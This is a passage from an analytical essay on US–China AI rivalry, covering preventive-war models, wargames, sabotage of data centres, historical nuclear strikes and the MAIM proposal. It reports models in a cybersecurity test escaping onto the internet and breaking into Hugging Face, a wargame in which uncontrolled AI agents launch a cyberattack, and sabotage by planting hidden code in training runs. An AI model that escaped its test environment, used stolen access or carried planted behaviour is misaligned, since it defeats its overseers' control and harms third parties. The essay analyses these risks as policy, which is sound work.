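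That conclusion underrates how much a defender can do without building new submarines. It can send more of its existing ones to sea, disperse its launchers, and build decoys and tunnels, and Pimpale agrees that some of these measures are fairly quick. An attacker would have to launch thousands of satellites and interceptors, which its rival would probably notice. The attacker might hide some of them, for instance by disguising weapons as orbiting data centres, but a spy could reveal the whole plan.

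The most worrying exception is better analysis of data that a state already collects. The United States probably has far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. If AI suddenly allowed it to locate most of China's mobile launchers from this data, China would see no construction and might not know that it had to move them. The United States would still need to find China's submarines, but it could gain part of the capability in months rather than years.

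Because of this lag, a rival's new model may matter less to a worried follower's survival than the rival's satellite launches and interceptor factories. Watching those would give the follower more warning and more time to respond.

### What a partial advantage could change

AI might improve the odds of a disarming strike without making success certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a strike would be worthwhile. Let π be the chance that it disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of striking whether or not it works. If waiting costs nothing, the prize has to be worth at least

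V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose retaliation would kill 90 million people if a strike failed, and ignore I. To justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, the prize has to be worth at least 90 million lives. The threshold falls to 10 million lives at a 90% chance and about 900,000 at 99%. Greater accuracy therefore makes a strike much less irrational long before it makes one safe, although the prize would still have to be enormous.

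The paper contrasts this standoff with a race to AGI, where it assumes that the winner dominates everything and the loser therefore has no second strike. Fearon disputes this assumption. The states in the race already have nuclear weapons, so the loser would be defenceless only if AGI had somehow neutralised its arsenal.

Specialists also disagree about the value of destroying most of a rival's arsenal. Many academics think it would achieve little, because even a surviving tenth could devastate the attacker. US policy has long been based on the view that limiting the damage is worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If American leaders believe this, AI that exposed only part of China's arsenal could make them more willing to risk a confrontation, and Chinese leaders would have reason to fear that.

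Fearon thinks a planned attack is unlikely even then. He is more worried about an intense crisis or the start of a war, when each side might fear that the other was about to strike. Such an attack would be pre-emptive rather than preventive, but the AI competition could still have helped cause it. States might also protect their forces in ways that make accidents more likely, such as letting junior officers launch weapons or planning to fire as soon as a warning arrives.

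AI could make warnings of a missile attack less reliable. In 1983, a Soviet system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states are less likely to automate such decisions if they are confident in their second strike. A state that feared AI had exposed its weapons might therefore hand more of its defence to AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. Geist argues that AI could greatly affect nuclear stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

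Nuclear deterrence also gives much less protection to territory outside the nuclear states. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better AI could give similar advantages to whoever used it first. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and Fearon notes that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. He guesses that AI would help defenders more once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground. But a state that expected the military balance around Taiwan to turn against it could have a motive to fight sooner, even if both nuclear arsenals were perfectly safe from attack.

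Cyberweapons could make such a war more or less likely. Fearon thinks that if each side suspected the other had penetrated its systems, both might be more reluctant to start any complex operation. Rendall and colleagues consider a worse case, in which a state doesn't realise that its systems have already failed and goes to war expecting to win.

A country that leads in AI might also get its way without fighting, but Winter-Levy doubts that this would work against a nuclear state on issues that state cared about deeply. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's wealth, yet sanctions and cyber operations have a poor record of coercing Russia or North Korea. Technological superiority didn't bring the United States victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan either.

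These cases are less reassuring about losses that come gradually. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over its companies losing customers or over foreign propaganda that made its citizens distrust one another. A follower could lose a lot of influence this way. But such losses tend to build up slowly, which gives the two sides more time to bargain, and no single loss would justify a nuclear war.

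### The prize and the cost of attacking

If China's second strike is secure, American leadership in AI cannot give the United States control over China's territory or government, so China has less to fear from falling behind. Attacking the United States to avoid falling behind would also risk nuclear retaliation. Both considerations favour waiting, and both apply equally to an American government that feared a Chinese lead.

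A second-strike capability does little to reduce the danger of people losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race carries three risks: a rival could overtake the state that starts it, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of the AI. China can threaten to retaliate if the United States uses AI against it, but that threat would not stop an American company from accidentally losing control of a system. Delaney notes that such a loss of control would be no better for China than American domination. A follower that took this risk seriously could have a reason to halt the leader's project even if its own nuclear forces were safe. The same risk would give the leader less reason to race.

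If AI does threaten the follower's nuclear forces, the follower could lose everything in the future, but attacking now is as dangerous as ever because the leader's weapons still work. The follower's weapons still work too, so it could threaten to let a crisis escalate unless the leader stopped. In Fearon's auction, a state that expects to lose its independence should be willing to bid higher than one that only wants to extend its lead. Attacking becomes less dangerous for the leader as it gets better at finding and intercepting the follower's weapons. The follower therefore has the greater incentive to force a confrontation early, while the leader has more reason to wait until its new weapons are ready.

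## Acting on uncertain knowledge of a rival's progress

A follower that forces an early confrontation is relying on a forecast. The rival's AI may never threaten the follower's nuclear forces, or may do so much later than the follower's intelligence agencies expect. The bargaining model can show how likely the threat has to be before attacking looks better than waiting.

In the base example, fighting now is worth 5.0 to the declining state. Suppose that, with probability q, the rising state will gain a decisive advantage next year, leaving the declining state with nothing from then on. If the advantage doesn't arrive, fighting next year will still be worth 5.0 to the declining state, or 4.5 today. The rising state can offer at most the whole good this year, worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 4.5(1 − q), and war is better once q passes about 11%, the limit mentioned earlier.

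That figure comes from comparing the losses from two possible mistakes. If the state attacks when no shift was coming, it gets 5.0 instead of 5.5, a loss of 0.5. If it waits and the shift arrives, it gets 1.0 instead of 5.0, a loss of 4.0. The second loss is eight times the first, so the state attacks if it thinks the chance of a shift is greater than one in nine.

In general, if W is the value of war today and δ is the discount factor (0.9 here), the state prefers war when

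q > (1 − (1 − δ)W) / (δW).

A costlier war lowers W and so raises the threshold.

| Cost of war per year | Value of war today | Threshold for q if the state gets the whole good this year | Threshold for q if it gets 0.60 of the good this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 11% | 2% |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 17% | 6% |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 26% | 11% |
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 44% | 22% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | No probability is enough | 56% |

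The last column is probably more realistic, since rising states rarely concede everything. In that case, even a war that costs 0.50 a year can look worthwhile to a government that thinks a decisive shift is more likely than not.

These costs are averages, so a small chance of nuclear war can account for most of them. Suppose a conventional war costs 0.10 a year and a nuclear war costs 10. A 1% chance of escalation raises the average cost to about 0.20, and the state attacks if q is above 17%, even when its rival offers the whole good. A 4% chance raises the cost to about 0.50, and the state waits whatever it believes about its rival's AI. The decision can therefore depend on whether the chance of escalation is 1% or 4%, which no intelligence agency can reliably determine.

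The formula leaves out the chance to learn more. If q is 20%, the state expects at most 4.6 from waiting and 5.0 from war, so it attacks. If it could find out in time whether the shift was coming, it would attack only if it was, and could expect 5.4. A government in this position should spend a good deal on better intelligence, and a rival that expects no such shift should want to supply it.

The formula also assumes that the attack would stop the shift if the attacker won. But a government that doesn't know whether a secret project exists probably doesn't know where it is either, and an attack that misses brings the damage of war without removing the danger. Leaders also don't have a single value of q. If half of a president's advisers say 2% and the other half say 30%, the average is 16%, which is enough for war in the first row of the table, but it would make more sense to find out which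 half is right than to act on the average.

### Hidden projects and mistaken wars

The rising state can influence q, because it chooses whether to start a dangerous project and how much of it to hide. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) includes this choice in a model of preventive war. The threat of attack deters only investments that a rival can see, so a rising state that can hide an investment may be tempted to present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

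Spies and satellites can keep the peace without finding every secret project. In the base example, suppose the rising state can spend the equivalent of one year's good on a secret project that would give it a decisive advantage next year. If the project stays secret, the rising state gets 8.0 after subtracting what it spent. If its rival discovers the project and attacks, it gets 2.0. Without the project, it gets 4.5. The project is therefore a bad gamble if the chance of discovery is above about 58%.

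Below that level, neither side can safely stick to one policy. If the rising state always built the project, its rival would always attack. If it never did, its rival would stop attacking, and the rising state would gain by building. In the model's equilibrium, both sides are therefore unpredictable. The rising state builds just often enough that a rival who has seen nothing puts the chance of a hidden project at 11%. The rival sometimes attacks on that basis, and eight out of nine of those attacks hit a state that was not building the project.

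Real governments don't choose between war and peace at random, but the calculation shows why mistaken wars need not come from stupidity or bad faith. It also fits Debs and Monteiro's result that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that aren't arming. If war costs 0.40 a year instead of 0.10, the attacker needs to be 44% sure, and the share of its attacks that are mistaken falls from 89% to 56%. Less costly and more effective ways of attacking an AI project would therefore make attacks on weak evidence more common.

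Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors had found an Iraqi nuclear programme far more advanced than Western intelligence agencies had believed. When the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies lost much of their information about what Iraq was doing. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed. The inspectors returned that November, and by March they had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States still invaded. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

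The discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a programme made the lack of evidence in 2003 less reassuring. Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt, since he feared looking weak to Iran. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made American officials less willing to tolerate small risks. The journalist Ron Suskind later reported that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to respond to even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. That threshold is far lower than any in the table.

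American leaders also expected an easy war. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the invasion took Baghdad in about three weeks. Thousands of Americans and well over 100,000 Iraqis then died during the occupation. Historians still argue about how much weapons mattered as a motive for the war, so it cannot settle whether the model is right. It does show that a government can badly misjudge both the probability of a threat and the harm that acting on it will cause. An attack on Chinese or American AI would look much more dangerous from the start, which ought to make leaders demand better evidence.

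### What outsiders can see

Some inputs to AI are hard to hide. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Large data centres take up a lot of land and draw as much power as a town, so satellites can find them. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that governments and companies can already make informed estimates of how much compute others have. Anyone with access to a released model can also test it.

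Smuggling chips and renting compute abroad make it hard to tell how much compute a country has. Knowing where the chips are also doesn't show what they are used for, because a data center that runs a coding assistant for customers looks much like one that runs thousands of copies of the same model to do AI research.

Algorithmic progress is even harder to observe. If a laboratory learns to train an equally good model with half the compute, its existing data centres can train twice as many such models, with no change visible in satellite images. A large enough Chinese discovery could offset much of the American lead in compute before any American agency noticed. Kreps points out that inspectors could count missiles, whereas progress in AI is contained in datasets, private code and private computing clusters.

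Outsiders also can't test a model that a developer keeps for internal use. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. That delay equals the average gap that Epoch AI found between American and Chinese models, so public rankings could miss a lead as large as the one they measure. Such delays had probably shrunk by 2025. Brundage reports that leading companies were then describing outside testing that lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months.

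Access to the strongest models has not become steadily more open, however. When the US government limited two of Anthropic's top models to American citizens in June 2026, ordinary foreign researchers could no longer test them directly. The next month, as CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts, OpenAI revealed that models in a cybersecurity test had reached the internet and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. A developer can learn something of great strategic importance from a private test, and other governments may have to rely on its account.

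A developer's own government may not know much more about the developer's progress than a rival government does. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that governments in simulated crises depended on the information the developer chose to share. If the US government would struggle to find out what an American laboratory had built, Chinese analysts might reasonably doubt an official US statement that the laboratory had built nothing dangerous.

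Foreign intelligence agencies have ways of learning about a rival's progress. Brundage cites a RAND assessment that the leading companies are years from being able to reliably stop sophisticated state hackers. Poor security may therefore reassure a rival by letting it see that it has little to fear. But theft reveals what a laboratory has now, and the decision to attack depends on what the laboratory will have next year, which its own researchers may not know.

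### A long uncertain period or a fast race

Kreps and Brundage disagree about what would make a disastrous misjudgement most likely. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is a long period in which everyone expects AGI but cannot tell how close a rival is. States may then mistake defensive projects for offensive ones, assume the worst and decide to strike before their rival gets stronger. She would prefer a faster transition, provided that governments can follow it through signs such as published test results and the scale of training runs. She cites the early nuclear age as a precedent, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

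Brundage thinks that speed is dangerous in itself. Competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in their 2025 policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did so. The United States and the Soviet Union took years to develop the ideas, diplomatic channels and habits that made their rivalry fairly stable. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike on incomplete information. Brundage calls such a strike pre-emptive war, but it would be preventive war.

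He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Better knowledge of a rival's research would do little to prevent this kind of war.

Their timetables explain part of the disagreement. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which could mean a long and anxious wait. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has been closer to his timetable than to hers. If that continues, the period she worries about will be short whether or not anyone follows her advice.

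Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a long uncertain period carries a 3% chance each year that one government attacks because it misjudges the other. Over 20 years the total risk is about 46%. A two-year transition would be just as dangerous if the annual risk were about 26%, nearly nine times higher. Kreps's position therefore depends on a faster transition not raising the annual risk that much, and on the long period being dangerous throughout. But a state has little reason to attack over a shift it expects in ten years, as the earlier examples showed, so the danger in the early years may be close to zero.

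Kreps's argument also assumes that accurate information would be reassuring. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the official estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. This reassured Washington, but when the Pentagon announced how far ahead the United States was, Moscow learned that the Americans knew how weak the Soviet force was. Some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. In the base example, better information prevents war if the true chance of a decisive shift is 5%, but makes war more likely if the true chance is 40%.

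The collection's editors suggest that the dispute depends on whether competitive pressure has the effects Brundage describes, and whether it makes transparency less likely. Kreps wants a fast, visible race, so her case fails if fast races tend to become secret. She recognises this problem, noting that a state that opens up its work may lose its advantage if its rival does not.

The behaviour of AI companies offers some early evidence for both Brundage's view and Kreps's. Shorter testing periods support Brundage's claim about corner-cutting. But a company that hurries its models to market also reveals what it can do, which supports Kreps's view. Government restrictions like those of June 2026 could undo this benefit just as AI becomes important enough to fight over. If companies and governments keep publishing test results on their strongest models through 2027, Kreps's fast and visible transition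 will look much more achievable. At present, the greater risk seems to be that rivals will lose sight of each other's progress when they most need to see it, which favours Brundage's view.

Kreps hopes AGI could reduce misunderstandings, for instance by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or who would suffer from sanctions. Governments could build their own systems and agree on common ways of testing them. This might help a little, but a forecast can change a leader's decision only if the leader trusts it, and Kreps accepts that the systems could repeat the flawed assumptions of the people who use them.

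### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how fast it is actually approaching or what it will do. On this view, the value of q in the formula is the one the leader believes to be true. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

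Mueller therefore advises a state that is ahead not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI when its rival is already nervous. The US government would find this advice hard to follow, because AI companies influence public expectations more than it does. The companies have every reason to make large claims when seeking investment, and analysts in Beijing can treat those claims as evidence.

Attempts to reassure a rival can also backfire. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation that he helped organise. The American team believed it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing for combat. The simulation wasn't about AI, where signals would be even harder to read. A laboratory that paused its public releases might be acting cautiously or hiding a breakthrough.

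### Rehearsing the decision

Nobody has yet observed how a government responds to a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers study the decision through role-playing exercises. In October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven reported that RAND had run its Day After AGI exercises 52 times, using nine scenarios. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

In the format described in one *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people meet for two hours without having to prepare. They often play senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. The players face a crisis in two stages, discuss the options and recommend a policy to the president.

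The most relevant scenario is Two Moonshots. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of it in another *Infinite Potential* report, which at the usual size would have involved roughly 60 to 100 players in total. In the first stage, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

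Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulations to speed up American companies, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

Their answers to that question shaped what they were prepared to do. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that could help American AI at the expense of stability with China. Players who worried most about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. All the players had the same briefing, so their differences came largely from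 what they already believed. This supports Mueller's point fairly well, at least among Americans advising a fictional president.

Robot Insurgency, the scenario Smith and colleagues report on, tested uncertainty about past events rather than future ones. In four runs, players faced a huge cyberattack whose source the government couldn't identify. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In the second stage, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible, so a government that had already retaliated against China would have attacked the wrong target.

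RAND's *Infinite Potential* report describes its Societal Warfare games, which were run seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China exploited American anger about AI and job losses, then moved to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference in time to respond. RAND recommends that the US government get a better view of frontier AI development, including at home.

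Unlike these exercises, a newer game called Breakwater was built mainly to find out when a state would attack a rival's AI. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces it as a way to study when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they accept, and what steadies or destabilises the competition. RAND presents its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

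That caution applies to all such games. League and Dawson (2026) note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables. Players bring biases from their careers, and their mood varies from day to day. Games also push players to act more than real life does, because players have set aside time to make a decision that leaders in a real crisis could postpone.

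A small number of runs can also miss rare events. If leaders would choose to attack in 10% of crises like Two Moonshots, six runs would include no attack slightly more than half the time. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends across many more runs before judging which policies work best. Girven says the aim is to prepare governments, not to predict what they will do. Two Moonshots also puts every player on the American side, so it can't show how Chinese leaders would interpret the American response.

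Games could still help with the dispute between Kreps and Brundage. Researchers could give some groups a fast-moving crisis and others a slow one, then give half the groups in each condition reliable information about the rival's models and the other half only rumours. Enough runs would show whether speed or poor information did more to make players attack.

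## Sabotage and strikes on AI development, as acts and as threats

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project needs an attack that will do some good. Bombs and malware rarely eliminate a technology, so an attacker mostly gains time. An attack is worthwhile only if

T × v > k + e × L.

T is the delay in years, and v is what each year of delay is worth to the attacker. The attack itself costs k. It has a chance e of escalating into a wider conflict, which would do damage L.

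The base example gives a rough idea of how much escalation risk a declining state would accept. Suppose the two states split the gains from peace evenly, so that the declining state gets 0.60 of the disputed good each year. Delaying its rival's AI by a year is then worth 0.20 if the AI would reduce that share to 0.40, and 0.60 if it would leave the state with nothing. Suppose also that the state loses 0.05 by attacking, as in the earlier sabotage example, and another 10, the value of the whole good for all time, if the conflict escalates. The table shows the highest chance of escalation at which attacking still leaves the state better off.

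| Delay | AI would cut the attacker's share to 0.40 | AI would leave the attacker with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | No risk is acceptable | 1% |
| One year | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Three years | 5.5% | 17.5% |

Discounting would lower the last row slightly. In the previous section's example, the loss from a nuclear war was ten times as large, and using that figure would cut every limit to a tenth. Delaying a decisive weapon by a year would then justify a risk of only about one in 180.

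Delay is worth much more if the attacker uses it to catch up, because that prevents the shift in power. In the milder case, preventing the shift is worth 2.0, compared with 0.20 for delaying it, and the attack is worthwhile even if the chance of escalation is 19%. If the rival rebuilds before the attacker catches up, as when a follower seven months behind delays the leader by only six, the attacker faces the same problem again, and the rival will probably be better protected.

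The rival might also retaliate with sabotage or strikes of its own. If each side sets the other back by a year, the gap between them stays the same and both have suffered damage. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI might still welcome the extra year.

### How much time an attack on AI would buy

The largest AI projects are tempting targets because so much of their compute is in one place, at a site too large to hide or duplicate easily. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that training a model can take a cluster of more than 100,000 AI chips, and that a single training run may soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city.

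Companies are adding compute so quickly that an attack on a country's data centres may set it back by only a few months. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its suppliers will deliver another 100 over the next year and 200 the year after. If an attack now destroys half of what it has, the country needs six months to replace the loss. A year after the attack, it has 150 units instead of 200, and because deliveries have doubled, it is only three months behind schedule. Even if the attack had destroyed 90% of its compute, it would be only about five months behind at that point. This assumes that someone keeps paying for new data centres after the attack. Private investors might refuse, but a frightened government would probably pay.

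The attacked country's government could also move its surviving compute to where it mattered most. Suppose the country's leading laboratory has a fifth of the national total. An attack destroys 60% of everything, and the government gives all the surviving chips to the laboratory. The laboratory now has twice as much compute as before the attack. The project that worried the attacker would speed up, although hospitals and online shops would suffer.

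Attacking chip production would have a longer-lasting effect, since there are few advanced factories and new ones take years to build. It would also hurt many countries outside the dispute, and possibly the attacker. China, for instance, still depends partly on chips made in Taiwan.

A finished model is much harder to destroy than the data centre that trained it, because it is a set of files and its owner can keep copies in several places. Running it also takes less power than training it, about half as much according to the Modern War Institute. After an attack, the researchers would still know how to build the model, and part of that knowledge is in published papers. An attack after training can still limit how many copies a rival runs, which matters if the rival wants thousands of them doing research.

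An attacker gains most by acting early, when a rival's project has few chips and no finished model, but that is also when the evidence of danger is weakest. By the time the rival's AI is visibly transforming research, the rival may already have most of the compute and know-how it needs.

Sabotage can delay AI development without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to trust its own models with military work. Checking a model for hidden behaviour is difficult, so a believable claim could delay the victim by months. The tactic would work less well a second time, because the victim would have tightened its security and learned how to look for tampering.

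### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Nuclear programmes offer the best evidence on how long such delays last. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would supply plutonium for Iraqi bombs. Israel attacked before Iraq had started the reactor, partly because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. The raid removed that route to a bomb, and France never rebuilt the reactor. Iraq still had no nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

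Critics think Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor increased the danger of an Iraqi bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing an attempt. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid turned a hesitant programme into a determined secret one. *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) cites an estimate that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

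Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor clearly didn't end Iraq's interest in a bomb, and it drove the work into hiding. Iraq turned to enriching uranium at sites that foreign intelligence agencies mostly missed until after the Gulf War. The raid's effect on Iraq's ambitions is hard to isolate, because Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran that gave it other reasons to want a bomb. An attack on a large, visible AI project could also drive the work into hiding, replacing a project that foreigners can partly observe with one they can't.

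Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 had a more lasting result. Syria had relied on North Korean help and had little expertise of its own, and it did not rebuild. The United States and China have far more engineers and money than Syria did, and each has several companies able to train advanced models. China's dependence on foreign chips is its nearest equivalent to Syria's reliance on North Korea.

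Stuxnet, a malicious program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing their operators normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those it had installed. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that American officials estimated the attack had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) found the evidence for such a delay inconclusive, since Iran's production of enriched uranium kept growing.

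Stuxnet might have been worthwhile even if it delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, because it killed nobody and did not start a war. Iran couldn't be sure at first that anyone had attacked it. Covert sabotage of an AI project could be worthwhile for the same reason, even if the delay were short, though the target would have nuclear weapons and probably far better cyberweapons than Iran had in 2010.

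In June 2025, Israel and then the United States openly bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. In a leaked preliminary assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

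The disagreement was partly about what to count. Rebuilding an underground plant could take years, but Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and inspectors could no longer confirm where it was. A small secret plant might turn that uranium into material for several bombs. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, so outsiders lost much of the information they needed to judge how well the attack had worked.

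The strikes did not settle the dispute. By March 2026, the United States and Israel had begun a new bombing campaign against Iran (The Intercept, 2026). An estimate of one or two years' delay is therefore a poor guide to how long an attacker can wait before striking again. If it has to attack whenever the target recovers, it risks escalation each time.

These cases can also mislead because governments choose which programmes to attack. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines a wider set of cases, from the 1940s to 2000, in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. Both were more likely if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged sharply.

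All three conditions applied to the United States and China in 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered an attack and decided against it. The conditions therefore seem better at predicting which countries will consider an attack than which will carry one out. The study was also about programmes in countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so it is a poor guide to attacks on countries that already have them.

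The Soviet Union came closer to that situation in 1969. After fighting on the border with China, which by then had a few nuclear bombs, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack its nuclear facilities. The threat brought China back to talks about the border, but it also caused a dangerous war scare, in which China moved leaders out of Beijing and put its forces on alert. The Soviet Union never attacked, and China went on building nuclear weapons.

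### Iran's strikes on data centres

States have now attacked commercial data centres as well. In the first days of the 2026 war, Iran's Revolutionary Guard attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* reports that three facilities were hit. The strikes damaged buildings, started fires and cut off power to equipment, according to The Intercept. Banking services and apps stopped working properly, and Amazon urged customers to move their work out of the Middle East.

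Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that Iranian state media published a list of "enemy" sites. On 2 April, state media claimed that Iran had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. An analysis published by Georgia Tech repeats this only as an Iranian claim. It also describes a missile strike on 11 March, apparently by American or Israeli forces, on a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah.

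The Intercept and Truthdig both call the strikes on Amazon's data centres the first of their kind in a war. Hackers had attacked data centres before, but no state was known to have deliberately bombed one owned by a private company. The strikes showed that drones could disable part of a modern cloud network. Axios points out that data centres are protected against intruders, but not against drones and missiles.

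Iran's strikes on Amazon sites are much weaker evidence about preventive attacks on AI. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, so the strikes added little to the risk it already faced. The sites served customers across the region, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to delay the training of a model. Amazon's advice to customers also shows how a cloud company adapts, since it is hard to stop work by bombing one region if the work can move to another.

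The strikes have already prompted calls for a tougher American policy. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* proposes that the United States treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country. The United States would not specify which companies qualify, and would respond to the first violation with decisive force. In the delay test, such a policy raises both the chance of escalation and the damage. It would also commit a president to retaliate for an attack on a data center abroad, possibly before anyone had established who was responsible.

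### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If a threat to attack succeeds, nobody has to carry it out. This is the hope behind MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that races for dominance in AI endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of its AI, everyone may suffer. If it keeps control, it can threaten its rivals' survival.
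2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it is complete.
3. They have the means to do so, because sabotaging a large AI project is easier than protecting one.
4. The racing state foresees this and holds back.

The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states threaten a rival's AI project instead of the rival country itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position and that governments should make it more stable.

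The proposal's wording has shifted between carrying out sabotage and threatening it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online summary, states that countries trying to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the paper's April 2025 version, they threaten sabotage to deter their rivals, so having to carry it out would mean that deterrence had failed.

The proposed escalation ladder starts with spying on a rival's project and moves up to covert sabotage, then to overt cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply. The next step is physical attacks on data centres, and the last is threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state is meant to climb only as far as it needs to, with each step serving as a warning of the next.

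The proposed red line is roughly the point at which AI systems take over AI research and begin to improve themselves with little human help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to explain their escalation ladders in advance and build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could reassure rivals that a project was harmless.

These proposals ask governments to keep their own projects vulnerable. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can hack a project has less reason to bomb it. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting their missile defences so that each side could still retaliate. An AI company would find such vulnerability hard to accept, because the weaknesses that let China watch or disrupt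 a model could also let China, or a criminal group, steal it.

### Does MAIM describe the present?

Delaney separates the claim that MAIM will happen from the claim that it should. For it to happen, China must see the threat and act on it, and his figures above put the chance of that at 42%. The United States must then back down instead of risking a world war, which he considers 60% likely. Together these imply about a 25% chance that MAIM will hold the United States back.

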